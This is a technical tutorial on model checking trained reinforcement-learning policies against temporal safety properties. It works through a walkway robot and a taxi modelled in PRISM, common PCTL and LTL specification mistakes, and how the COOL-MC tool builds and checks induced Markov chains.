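# Model checking trained reinforcement-learning agents against temporal safety properties, and how far it scales

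## What it means to model check a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A model checker is a program that takes a mathematical description of a system and a precise requirement, and works out whether the system meets the requirement in every situation that can arise. Probabilistic model checking extends this to systems that involve chance, and its results are probabilities. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* dates the first algorithms to the 1980s and the first industrial-strength tools to the 2000s. Engineers have used these tools on wireless protocols, power management and models of biological processes.

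Model checking a trained agent starts after training, when the agent's way of choosing actions no longer changes. Someone writes a model of the environment, puts the agent into it, and uses a model checker to compute, for example, the probability that the agent ever crashes.

Trained agents are model checked because reward is a poor guide to safety. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue that rewards generally cannot express complex safety requirements. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that neural networks can misbehave under rare conditions, which trial runs alone cannot rule out. They also point out that an agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so a series of decisions that each look sound can still end in an accident.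 The most mature verification tools for neural networks miss this because they examine one decision at a time, whereas probabilistic model checking follows whole trajectories.

### The environment, the policy and the chain

Model checking needs a mathematical model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, including an initial state; a set of actions, some or all of them available in each state; and, for every state s and available action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, also includes a labelling in its definition. The labelling attaches to each state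 the named facts that are true in it, such as "collision" or "goal", so that requirements can refer to them.

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. The agent's policy, nowadays usually a trained neural network, is the rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes. In the simplest case, the policy always picks the same action π(s) in the same state s, so the probability of moving from s to s′ is P(s, π(s), s′). The result is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next. It is called the induced chain because the policy and the MDP together produce it. The model checker analyzes this chain.

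For example, a robot has to cross a narrow walkway. The model has four states, start, edge, goal and fallen, each labelled with its own name. At start, the trained policy chooses to cross, which takes the robot to goal with probability 0.9 and to edge with probability 0.1. At edge, the policy chooses to scramble, which takes the robot to start or fallen with probability 0.5 each. Goal and fallen are final states, so in the Markov chain each leads back to itself with probability 1.

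A state is reachable if the agent can get to it from the initial state with probability above zero. All four states of the walkway are reachable. If the MDP also had a ladder up to a roof, and the policy never chose to climb it, the roof would be a state of the MDP but could be left out of the induced chain. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that uses this fact, querying the neural network only in states reachable under its policy.

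Many training algorithms produce a policy that draws its action at random, with some probability π(a|s) for each action a. The induced chain then averages over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s, a, s′)

Skipping the averaging and keeping only the most likely action in each state can hide unsafe behavior. Gross and Spieker tested a policy on a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber and found a collision probability of 0 when it was restricted to its most likely actions, but 1 when all its actions were included. The difference probably arises because there was no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move, repeated forever, makes a collision certain.

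Both kinds of policy lack memory, so the choice depends only on the current state. Kwiatkowska and Parker show that when a policy has memory, the states of the induced chain become whole histories, and there can be infinitely many of them. Even a robot that scrambled on its first visit to the edge and did something else on later visits would need two copies of the edge in its chain. Gross and Spieker's method excludes policies with memory and requires discrete states and actions.

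### Stating the requirement

Requirements also need a formal language, and the standard one here is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its central operator, P, expresses the probability that a run of the system has some property over time. *The P operator*, a page in the manual of the PRISM model checker, explains the notation, which Storm also accepts. Four forms cover most of what people ask about agents.

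"Eventually", written F, is true of a run if a label is true at some point along it, so `P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]` means that the probability of ever colliding is at most 0.01. F can also take a step limit. For example, `F<=100 "collision"` is true if a collision happens within the first 100 steps. "Always", written G, is true if a label stays true along the entire run. "Until", written U, combines two labels, and `"a" U "b"` is true if b is true at some point and a is true at every point before that.

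Each form takes either a threshold or a question mark. With a threshold the result is true or false. With `P=?` the result is the probability itself, which PRISM reports for the initial state. For the walkway the four forms give these values:

| Query | In words | Value from start |
|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "fallen" ]` | the robot ever falls | 1/19 ≈ 0.0526 |
| `P=? [ F<=2 "fallen" ]` | it falls within two steps | 0.05 |
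| `P=? [ G !"fallen" ]` | it never falls | 18/19 ≈ 0.9474 |
| `P=? [ !"edge" U "goal" ]` | it reaches the goal without touching the edge first | 0.9 |

The exclamation mark means "not". "Until" is the basic operator of the four. "Eventually b" is shorthand for "true until b", and the probability of always avoiding a fall is 1 minus the probability of eventually falling.

Formulas can also be nested. A threshold formula is true or false in each state, so it can be used as a label inside a larger formula. For example, `P=? [ F P>=0.5 [ F "fallen" ] ]` is the probability of ever reaching a state from which the probability of falling is at least 0.5. On the walkway this is 0.1, the probability of ever reaching the edge.

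### Solving the walkway by hand

The probability of falling within two steps is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because the only way to fall that soon is to move from the start to the edge and then fall.

Without a time limit the robot can get back to start and run the same risk again. Let x be the probability of ever falling from start, and y the same probability from the edge. From goal the probability is 0 and from fallen it is 1, so

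x = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · y

y = 0.5 · x + 0.5 · 1

Substituting the second line into the first gives x = 0.05x + 0.05, so x = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, about 0.0526. The probability of falling from the edge, y, is 10/19, a little over one half. Adding the probabilities of falling on the first round (0.05), the second (0.05²), the third (0.05³), and so on gives the same value of x.

If the probability of falling must be at most 0.051, then `P<=0.051 [ F<=2 "fallen" ]` is true, because the probability of falling within two steps is 0.05. `P<=0.051 [ F "fallen" ]` is false, because the probability of ever falling is 0.0526. The property becomes false at a time limit of four steps, where the probability reaches 0.0525. These checks use the same policy and model and differ only in the time limit, so anyone reading a verification result should look at the time limit before the probability.

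A model checker does the same thing on a larger scale. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe the procedure for "until", which also covers "eventually". The checker first searches the graph of states for those where the probability is exactly 0 and those where it is exactly 1. Each remaining state gets one unknown and one linear equation, which sets its probability to the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by the chance of moving to each. The search has to come first because the goal state leads only to itself, so its equation would be "x = x", which any number solves. Once the search has fixed such states at 0, the system has a unique solution. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of states.

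Kwiatkowska and Parker call the results numerically exact, in contrast to simulation, but the results can depend on when the solver stops. Large systems of equations are often solved by iterative methods, which start from 0, recompute every state's value from its successors, and stop when the values barely change. On the walkway, the successive values for start are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.0525 and so on upwards. A solver that stopped as soon as no value moved by more than 0.1 would halt at 0.05 and wrongly find the walkway within the limit of 0.051. Storm's default tolerance of one in a million gives the right result for the walkway. When Volk and colleagues loosened the tolerance to 0.1 on a board game, the computed chance of winning dropped from 0.6314 to 0.5815.

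### The best that any policy could do

A fall probability of 0.0526 may be due to a failure of training, or it may be the lowest that the walkway permits. To find out which, one has to examine the actions in the MDP that the policy did not choose.

Give the robot a second action at the edge, retreat, which always brings it back to start. A policy that retreats has y = x, so x = 0.1x, and the only solution is x = 0. Some policy therefore never falls. The model checker finds this without trying out policies one by one, by putting a minimum into the equation for the edge:

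y = min(0.5x + 0.5, x)

In PRISM's notation the query is `Pmin=? [ F "fallen" ]`, and its counterpart `Pmax=?` gives the highest probability over all policies. On the walkway the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1/19, so by this measure the trained policy is as bad as any policy in the model. Training could still have optimised its reward correctly. A run lasts 1.16 steps on average with scrambling and 1.22 with retreating, so a reward that only penalised time would favour scrambling.

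Published cases show similar gaps. In *COOL-MC*, a study of maintenance planning for three bridges, Gross (2026) trained a policy under which at least one bridge fails within twenty years with probability 3.55%, while the best possible policy in the same model has a failure probability of 0. Gross made up the deterioration rates, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute figures. In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, Gross and Spieker found that the trained policy got its chicken across the road with probability 0.7, while the best possible probability in the model is 1.0. In both cases the model allows a better policy, so better training could in principle remove the shortfall. Retraining would not have helped if the best possible value had been just as poor.

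When an MDP has no fixed policy, PRISM defines a threshold formula as true only if the bound holds for every policy. `P<=0.051 [ F "fallen" ]` is therefore false on the walkway's MDP, although the retreating policy easily satisfies it. A formula that is true on the MDP also holds for the trained policy, but the trained policy may still satisfy a formula that is false on the MDP.

### Testing, synthesis and shielding

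Testing means running the agent for many episodes and counting failures. A thousand episodes on the walkway would produce about 53 falls, with a standard error of about 0.007 on the estimated probability. That error is far too large to distinguish 0.0526 from 0.051, and reducing it to half the gap between them would take about 75,000 episodes. Rare events are even harder to measure. An accident that happens once in ten thousand episodes will be absent from a batch of a thousand about nine times in ten. Testing does have the large advantage of not needing a list of states, and sampling with proper confidence bounds is a verification method in its own right.

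In synthesis, the model checker computes a policy instead of checking a given one. Volk and colleagues did this for First Orchard, a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the highest chance of winning wins with probability 0.6314. They then held this policy fixed, built its induced chain, and verified that it picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.7726. Synthesizing a policy for the cherries alone raises this probability to 0.9121, the highest any policy can achieve.

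The main reason to train a neural network, rather than have a model checker compute an optimal policy, is the size of the MDP. The numbers of states and joint actions in the bridge model multiply with every bridge, and Gross points out that solving the full MDP becomes intractable as the number of bridges grows. The chain induced by a trained policy can be much smaller than the MDP, so checking that policy may remain possible when computing an optimal one is not. In that case, however, the trained policy can't be compared with the best possible one.

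Shielding is applied earlier, while the agent is still learning, and the shield can also stay in place when the agent runs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure on small grid worlds with lava. A program computes the risk of every action in every state from a model and a safety property. At each training step, the shield blocks the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agents earned high reward early and seldom slipped into the lava. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but it ran into lava throughout training.

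Gross and colleagues say their tool verifies trained policies rather than guiding training. A developer can also combine the two approaches, using a shield during training and model checking the policy afterwards. An agent trained behind a shield never had to learn to avoid lava on its own, so it may behave badly once the shield is removed. Checking the policy without its shield would show whether it does.

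### What a result covers

A result applies to one policy, in one model, for one property. Further training may change the network's choices, in which case the old result no longer applies. The result also depends on the initial state. The robot falls with probability 0.0526 from start but 0.526 if placed at the edge, which can't be inferred from the first figure alone.

The most serious restriction is that the result depends on the model, because the calculation takes the model's probabilities as given. Volk and colleagues tested how much this can matter in the orchard game by letting the probability of each face of the die differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36. The best achievable chance of winning, 0.6314 with a fair die, then ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961. They remark that the die had a much larger influence than the player's strategy. An agent's model of traffic or of ageing steel is unlikely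 to have smaller errors than these.

The property, finally, covers only what its formula expresses. A robot that never left start would satisfy every limit on falling.

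## Modelling the environment and writing the property

Before a model checker can run, someone has to model the environment and write the property. The checker cannot detect mistakes in either, and a wrong model or property usually still produces a plausible number.

### An environment in the PRISM language

PRISM has its own modelling language, which Storm and COOL-MC also read. As an example, consider a taxi on a road of four cells, with a taxi rank at the western end and a railway station at the eastern end. The taxi has to bring two passengers, one after the other, from the rank to the station on a tank of ten units of fuel. Each attempt to drive one cell burns one unit, and one attempt in ten fails because of traffic.

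```
mdp
const int MAX_FUEL = 10;
const double jam = 0.1;

module taxi
  x       : [0..3] init 0;       // 0 = rank, 3 = station
  fuel    : [0..MAX_FUEL] init MAX_FUEL;
  jobs    : [0..2] init 0;       // finished jobs
  onboard : bool init false;     // passenger in the car

  [east] jobs<2 & fuel>0 -> 1-jam : (x'=min(x+1,3)) & (fuel'=fuel-1)
                          + jam   : (fuel'=fuel-1);
  [west] jobs<2 & fuel>0 -> 1-jam : (x'=max(x-1,0)) & (fuel'=fuel-1)
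                          + jam   : (fuel'=fuel-1);
  [east] jobs<2 & fuel=0 -> true;
  [west] jobs<2 & fuel=0 -> true;
  [pick] jobs<2 -> (onboard'=(onboard | x=0));
  [drop] jobs<2 & onboard & x=3 -> (jobs'=jobs+1) & (onboard'=false);
  [drop] jobs<2 & !(onboard & x=3) -> true;
endmodule

label "empty" = fuel=0;
label "done"  = jobs=2;
```

According to the PRISM manual, variables are normally either integers within a fixed range or true/false values. A state is one combination of values, so these declarations allow 4 × 11 × 3 × 2 = 264 states. The lines with arrows are guarded commands. Each has the action's name in square brackets, followed by the guard, a condition that determines which states the command applies in. The possible outcomes follow the arrow, each with its probability, and a prime marks a variable's new value. The `east` action moves the taxi one cell and burns a unit of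 fuel with probability 0.9, and only burns the fuel with probability 0.1. Variables not listed in an outcome keep their values, and `true` means nothing changes. PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command don't sum to one.

A simple policy can stand in for a trained network here. It picks up a passenger at the rank, drives to the station, drops the passenger off, drives back and repeats. The two jobs take nine successful moves, so the policy finishes them if at least nine of its ten possible attempts succeed, which has probability 0.7361.

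The commands for driving on an empty tank follow COOL-MC's documentation, which recommends making every action available in every state because an agent that chooses an unavailable one during training gets a penalty. The documentation also advises against writing loops for final states, so the fragment has no command for `jobs=2`.

A state in which no command is enabled is a deadlock. By default, PRISM adds a loop to each deadlock and logs a warning. The loop is correct for a finished shift, but a typo in a guard can also leave the taxi deadlocked halfway down the road, where it never runs out of fuel. The query `filter(print, "deadlock")` lists all deadlocks, and here every state on the list should have `jobs=2`. Overlapping guards are harder to notice. If two commands for `east` are enabled in the same state, PRISM logs a warning for a Markov chain, but for an MDP it treats them as two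 valid choices.

### Variables and probabilities

The variables have to determine the probabilities of the next state and whether each label is true, and they have to include everything the agent observes. Without `onboard`, the effect of `drop` at the station would depend on whether the taxi had picked someone up earlier, and the process would no longer be Markov. Gross and colleagues use a taxi on a two-dimensional grid where passengers appear at several places, so their state also includes the coordinates of the passenger and the destination. Some variables exist only to make the PRISM code work, and COOL-MC has an option to hide these from the agent.

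Real fuel is continuous, so the modeller has to divide it into units, and smaller units mean more states. A tank of a hundred units instead of ten would raise the 264 combinations to 2,424. Even if the modeller rounds the fuel level down, which seems cautious, the computed risk may be lower than the true risk, because the network also receives the rounded level and may drive differently as a result.

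Medical data need much coarser discretisation. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 records of intensive-care patients, in which each state is a cluster of similar patient conditions. The PRISM model contains only the cluster's number, and the policy receives the values of 47 clinical features at the cluster's centre. The check therefore covers only the policy's choices at the cluster centres. A real patient's readings will differ from those at the centre, and the policy could choose a different treatment for them.

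The transition probabilities can come from the rules of a game, from data or from expert judgment. Estimates from patient records are weakest for treatments that doctors rarely used, and a trained policy may well prefer those treatments. If the modeller can only give a range for a probability, PRISM accepts an interval and computes the lowest and highest results. For example, if traffic stops between 5% and 15% of the taxi's attempts, the simple policy's probability of finishing both jobs is between 0.54 and 0.91.

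### Agents that need several frames or have memory

An agent that plays a video game usually receives the last few frames together, because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The model's state then has to include the earlier frames. If the taxi's policy observed the previous cell along with the current one, the model would need another variable, `px : [0..3]`, and every command would need the extra update `(px'=x)`. PRISM computes updates from the old values, so `px` receives the cell the taxi is leaving. With k frames, the number of combinations can grow as the k-th power of the number of observations, but in practice many of them never occur. For example, the taxi moves at most one cell at a time, so only 10 of the 16 pairs of cells are possible.

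Recurrent networks are a worse problem because they carry an internal memory from one step to the next, and this memory consists of real numbers that may never repeat exactly. A step limit keeps the induced chain finite, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the limit. The published case studies avoid this problem by defining the policy as memoryless, as Gross does in the sepsis study and in a study of platelet ordering at a blood bank.

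An agent that observes too little is much easier to deal with. If the taxi had no fuel gauge, `fuel` would stay in the model but the network would not receive it. If O(s) is what the agent observes in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ becomes P(s, π(O(s)), s′), and the result is still an ordinary Markov chain. The only difficulty is in comparing the agent with the best possible policy. `Pmax=?` on the MDP is the maximum over policies that can use `fuel`, so the trained taxi might fall short of it even if it had learned well.

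### The gap between simulator and model

Most agents learn in a simulator rather than a PRISM model. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, points out that the benchmarks researchers use most, such as Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, are black-box programs without a formal model. These benchmarks share a standard programming interface, Gymnasium (formerly OpenAI Gym), through which the agent sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. Anyone who wants to model check an agent from such a benchmark has to write the model by hand.

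COOL-MC can avoid this by presenting a PRISM model to the agent as a Gym environment. The agent then trains on the same process that the checker analyses, and the only remaining gap is between the model and the world. A user can also supply two environments, a Gym simulator for training and a PRISM model for verification. Gross and colleagues write that the tool then assumes no formal relation between the two, so a user could train an agent in one environment and verify it in a very different one.

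The paper itself uses two environments for Frozen Lake, a small Gym game in which the agent has to cross slippery ice to reach a frisbee. A move goes in the intended direction in 33.33% of cases. The paper's appendix lists a constant `slippery = 0.333` for the PRISM model, while the example command in COOL-MC's documentation sets `control=0.33`. The difference is unlikely to matter in this game, but such discrepancies are easy to miss. A cruder mismatch occurs if the network's first output means "left" in the simulator and "up" in the model, because the checker then analyses a policy that nobody trained. The two environments may also end episodes at different points. Many simulators cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, but a PRISM model does so only if it has a step counter or the property has a time limit.

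One way to find mismatches is to replay recorded episodes. The user logs each step in the simulator as a state, an action and a next state, translates the states into values of the PRISM variables, and looks up the step's probability in the model. A single step with probability 0 proves that the model and the simulator differ. The user can also generate random paths through the model with PRISM and check them against the simulator, but this requires starting the simulator in a chosen state. Replay finds missing and impossible steps quickly, but wrong probabilities show up only in the frequencies of steps, which can take a lot of data to estimate. For example, telling a probability of 0.33 from one third with a standard error of half the gap would take about 80,000 moves.

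A second test compares the probability computed from the model with an estimate from the simulator. Gros and colleagues' tool runs a trained agent in any Gymnasium environment and returns a confidence interval for the probability of an event. Suppose traffic stops 12% of attempts in the taxi simulator, but the model assumes 10%. The true probability of finishing both jobs is then 0.658, while the model gives 0.736. An estimate from a thousand episodes has a standard error of about 0.015, so the difference would be clear. The episodes should be separate evaluation runs, because the agent still explores while it trains. On several benchmarks, Gros and colleagues found that the average rewards recorded during training mostly fell outside the confidence intervals from evaluation runs.

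Agreement between the model and the simulator is weaker evidence than disagreement, because it concerns only one policy and one event, and two errors in the model can cancel out. It also provides very little evidence about accidents too rare to appear in the sample. Replay and comparison together can show that a model is wrong, but for the rare cases somebody still has to read the simulator's code alongside the PRISM file.

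### Three requirements in PCTL

Suppose that the taxi company has three requirements, and that an engineer translates them as follows.

| Requirement | First attempt in PCTL |
|---|---|
| In at most one shift in twenty does the taxi run out of fuel on the road | `P<=0.05 [ F "empty" ]` |
| In at least 70% of shifts, the taxi finishes both jobs without running out of fuel on the road first | `P>=0.7 [ !"empty" U "done" ]` |
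| Whenever a passenger is in the car, the passenger gets out within six steps with probability at least 0.9 | `onboard => P>=0.9 [ F<=6 !onboard ]` |

None of the three formulas expresses its requirement. The problem with the first two is the label. "Empty" is true whenever the fuel level is 0, including when the taxi reaches the station on its last unit and can still let the passenger out. The simple policy has an "empty" tank at some point with probability 0.6126, but in more than half of these cases it finishes its second job anyway. A better label is

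`label "stranded" = fuel=0 & jobs<2 & !(onboard & x=3);`

and the probability of ever being stranded is 0.2639. The second property fails with the old label, where the value is 0.3874, and holds with the new one, where it is 0.7361.

To test a label, one can look for states where it is true but the event it should name has not happened. For the taxi, `P=? [ F ("empty" & P>0 [ F "done" ]) ]` gives the probability of reaching an "empty" state from which the taxi can still finish. This probability should be 0 but is 0.3487. PRISM's simulator also displays the value of every label along a path, which is often enough to find the mistake by eye.

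Labels in published models need the same scrutiny. In the sepsis model a state is only a number, so labels such as "high_sofa", for a high organ-failure score, have to be derived from the 47 features, and somebody has to choose the threshold. In the platelet study, Gross used a full inventory as a sign of potential wastage. But platelets last only about five days and can expire on a half-empty shelf, so the computed 1.1% probability of a full inventory is not the probability of wastage. Labels can also record the agent's actions. In the bridge study, Gross labelled each state of the induced chain with the maintenance action the policy chose there, so formulas could refer to those choices directly.

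### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

A second policy, which chooses `drop` in every state and never leaves the rank, shows what else can go wrong.

| Query | Simple policy | Parked taxi |
|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "stranded" ]` | 0.2639 | 0 |
| `P=? [ F<=12 "stranded" ]` | 0.0083 | 0 |
| `P=? [ !"stranded" U "done" ]` | 0.7361 | 0 |
| `P=? [ F onboard ]` | 1 | 0 |

It is best to start with queries like these and apply the thresholds afterwards. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that one query's result decides every threshold property about the same event.

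The parked taxi satisfies the first requirement perfectly, like a walkway robot that never leaves the start. The until-property rules this out because it requires the taxi to finish its jobs. A separate property about finished jobs, such as `P>=0.7 [ F "done" ]`, does the same. COOL-MC's documentation pairs its taxi queries this way, with one for an empty tank and one for two finished jobs. Gross's platelet study computes both the probability of a full inventory and the probability of running out. A blood bank that never ordered anything would never have a full inventory, but it would soon run out. To test for this mistake, one can check a deliberately useless policy, such as the parked taxi. If it satisfies every property, the set of properties is incomplete.

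The choice of operator also matters. The *Property Specification* chapter of PRISM's manual describes a "weak until", written W, which is true even if the second condition never becomes true, as long as the first holds forever. The parked taxi satisfies `!"stranded" W "done"` with probability 1.

The third formula has a different defect. PRISM evaluates a property in the initial state unless told otherwise, and in the initial state nobody is in the car. An implication with a false condition is true, so the formula holds for every policy whatsoever. Older versions of PRISM checked such formulas in all states, which makes this an easy mistake to copy from old examples. The correct version is

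`P>=1 [ G (onboard => P>=0.9 [ F<=6 !onboard ]) ]`

and it is false for the simple policy. If that policy picks up its second passenger with only three units of fuel left, all three moves have to succeed, and the probability of that is 0.729.

The parked taxi satisfies even the corrected formula, but only vacuously, because it never has a passenger. The last query in the table, `P=? [ F onboard ]`, checks for this. If the condition of an implication has probability 0 of ever becoming true, the implication is untested. PRISM also accepts `E [ F onboard ]`, which is true if some path leads to a state with a passenger on board, and can display that path. The user has to run this test on the induced chain, because on the full MDP some policy can always pick up a passenger, even if the policy being checked never does.

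The time limit is the easiest part of a formula to get wrong. With a limit of 12 steps, the simple policy is stranded with probability 0.0083, which an engineer might report as less than one per cent. At 13 steps the probability rises to 0.2639, because the taxi needs ten steps to use up its fuel and, if it gets far enough to pick up the second passenger, has also spent three steps on picking up and dropping off. An engineer can test a limit by raising it and checking whether the probability changes. COOL-MC's benchmark table includes such a test for an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles, and the collision probability is 0 at both 100 and 200 steps.

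Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem for a process that never ends. If a blood bank has a small chance of a shortage every week, a query without a time limit would give a probability of almost 1, which is useless. Gross found a 2.9% probability of a shortage within 200 steps. If the risk were spread evenly, the probability would be about 25% within 2,000 steps. The limit for such a process therefore has to come from the requirement. The limit counts steps of the model, so if the modeller splits each of the agent's decisions into two PRISM steps, a limit of 200 covers only 100 decisions.

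### When PCTL is not enough

In PCTL each temporal operator has to stand directly inside its own P. The formula above obeys this rule, with G inside one P and F inside another. Some requirements concern several events in the same run, and for those the rule gets in the way. For example, how likely is the walkway robot of the previous section to slip to the edge and still reach the goal? The PCTL formula `P=? [ F ("edge" & P>=0.4 [ F "goal" ]) ]` has the value 0.1, which is the probability of reaching the edge, since the robot's chances from there are good enough to meet the threshold. The intended formula is

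`P=? [ F ("edge" & F "goal") ]`

with no second P. Its value is 0.1 × 9/19, or about 0.047. The part in brackets belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), which allows any combination of temporal operators over a single run. PRISM and Storm both support it.

To check an LTL formula, the model checker first translates it into an automaton that reads the state labels along a run and tracks how much of the formula has come true. For the robot, the automaton has three states: the edge has not occurred yet, the edge has occurred but the goal has not followed, and both have occurred in that order. The checker then builds the product of the automaton and the Markov chain, in which each state pairs a robot state with an automaton state. Only six of the 12 possible pairs are reachable. The product has separate states for the robot at the start before any slip and at the start after one. Finding the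 probability of reaching the automaton's final state is now an ordinary "eventually" problem.

The automaton acts as a memory for the property, much as extra variables act as a memory for the agent. The user can also add this memory by hand, as a true/false variable that records whether the robot has touched the edge, and then write a plain PCTL formula. But the agent must not receive this variable as an input, because it was trained without it.

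LTL can also describe behavior that never ends. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to keep returning to two offices forever, written in LTL as `(G F "office1") & (G F "office2")`. Its automaton has three states in a cycle, and the robot meets the requirement if the automaton passes through its accepting state infinitely often. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain ends up in a group of states that it cannot leave, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often. The checker therefore finds the groups that contain an accepting state and computes the probability of entering one of them. The product can have as many states as the number in the chain multiplied by the number in the automaton, and the automaton can grow exponentially or worse with the length of the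 formula.

LTL does not replace PCTL, because the passenger requirement needs a probability threshold inside the formula and LTL cannot state one. PRISM lets users mix the two logics, but it does not support time limits in LTL. Mavridou (2025), in *Question about time-bounded operators*, a post on PRISM's user forum, tried to combine two time-limited conditions in one `P` operator, that an event does not happen during steps 0 to 5 and that it does happen by step 6. PRISM rejected the formula for this reason. This requirement can still be written with a single temporal operator, because it means that the event must first occur at step 6. In PRISM's interval notation, that is `!"event" U[6,6] "event"`.

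## Building the chain of reachable states and checking it

Once the model, the policy and the property are ready, COOL-MC builds the induced chain and passes it to Storm. By default, Storm would build the whole MDP from the PRISM file, with every available action in every state. COOL-MC replaces this step with a builder that queries the trained network in each new state and keeps only the action the network chooses.

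### The algorithm

Gross's sepsis study includes pseudocode for the builder. The version below does the same thing with a list of waiting states instead of a recursive function.

```
chain   = empty
waiting = [initial state]

while waiting is not empty:
    take a state s out of waiting
    if s is already in chain: skip it
    add s to chain, together with its labels
    if s is final, or the property is already decided in s:
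        give s a loop to itself
    else:
        a = policy(observe(s))              # one query to the network
        for every s' with P(s, a, s') > 0:
            add the transition s -> s' with probability P(s, a, s')
            put s' into waiting

result = storm(chain, property)
```

The function `observe` turns a state into the network's input, and the probabilities come from the PRISM commands.

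For the taxi from the previous section with its simple policy, the builder starts in the initial state, where the policy chooses `pick`. This action has one outcome, so the builder adds the same state with a passenger on board. There the policy drives east. The taxi reaches the next cell with probability 0.9 and stays at the rank with probability 0.1, with nine units of fuel left either way. The builder adds both states, queries the policy in each, and continues until every successor is already in the chain. The finished chain has 81 states, while the chain for the parked taxi has one. Of the 264 possible combinations of values, 118 are reachable under at least one policy.

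The builder can shrink the chain further by stopping wherever the property is already decided. On the walkway, `!"edge" U "goal"` is false for any run that touches the edge, so the builder stops there and leaves out the fall, which reduces the chain from four states to three. This is probably why Gross and Spieker list two sizes for the same policy in the game Freeway, 123 states for one property and 21 for another. A chain built for one property may therefore lack states needed to check another.

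The rest of COOL-MC is a Python program around this loop. Gross and colleagues wrap each agent in a common interface, so the builder works the same way whichever algorithm trained the agent. During training, COOL-MC generates one state at a time from the PRISM code. Neither training nor verification needs the full MDP in memory. A user can interrupt training at any point to check the current policy.

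### The network as a black box

The builder uses only the network's output for a given input, so the number and type of layers don't matter.

Other methods analyse the network's weights directly. Bacci and Parker translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This translation only works for certain kinds of network, and Gross and Spieker say that these methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons. But analysing the weights can cover a continuous range of inputs, such as every speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, whereas COOL-MC can only query the network at the individual states of a discretised model.

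Because the builder treats the network as a black box, it queries the network once for every state it expands. In the 2022 tool paper's benchmarks, building the chain took about 0.018 seconds per state for a network of width 128 and about 0.019 seconds for one of width 512. Quadrupling the width therefore had little effect on the build time, which would have roughly doubled with twice as many states. Solving the finished chain took no measurable time for either network.

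An extreme case is using a language model as the policy. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state in a text prompt, send it to an open model running locally, and convert the reply into an action. If the reply contains no valid action, the converter either uses a default or reports an error. The verified policy therefore includes the prompt, the language model and the converter, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs a new check.

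Language models normally choose their words at random, so the same prompt could produce "left" on one query and "down" on the next. Because the builder queries each state only once, the chain would record whichever action happened to be sampled. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb therefore fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The language models they tested generally did worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning on the same small grid worlds. The builder handled both kinds of agent without any change to the algorithm.

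### Frozen Lake and the taxi

The first published results come from Gross and colleagues' tool paper, which ran everything on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| States in the MDP | 17 | 8,576 |
| States in the induced chain | 14 | 252 |
| Transitions in the MDP | 152 | 39,608 |
| Transitions in the induced chain | 34 | 507 |
| Results | falls into the water: 0.18 | runs out of fuel: 0; finishes two jobs: 1 |
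| Time to build the chain | 0.25 s | 4.5 to 4.8 s |

This taxi drives on a two-dimensional grid, and its chain contains about 3% of the states in the MDP. The reduction is not always this large. In Gross's sepsis study, the trained policy can reach all 717 states of the model, so the chain has the same number of states but fewer transitions (35,045 instead of 112,821).

Frozen Lake is small enough to examine state by state. Its 4 × 4 grid has cells numbered from 0 to 15, and the agent starts at 0 and has to reach the frisbee at 15. Cells 5, 7, 11 and 12 are holes, and an agent that falls into one ends up in an extra state, 16. Each move has a one-third chance of going in the intended direction, a one-third chance of slipping to the left of it, and a one-third chance of slipping to the right.

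Storm solves the chain by computing a probability for every state, not just the initial one. Strictly speaking, asking for all of them goes beyond PCTL, but *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that Storm allows it. Gross and colleagues plotted the results as a heat map and described its main features. The policy below agrees with all the figures they report. Each cell shows its number, the chosen action and the probability of reaching the frisbee from that cell.

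```
 0 left 0.82     1 up    0.82     2 up   0.82     3 up 0.82
 4 left 0.82     5 hole           6 left 0.53     7 hole
 8 up   0.82     9 down  0.88*   10 left 0.76    11 hole
12 hole         13 right 0.88    14 down 0.94    15 frisbee
```

The starred figure for cell 9 applies after the move down succeeds. Before the move, the probability there is 0.82, the same as at the start.

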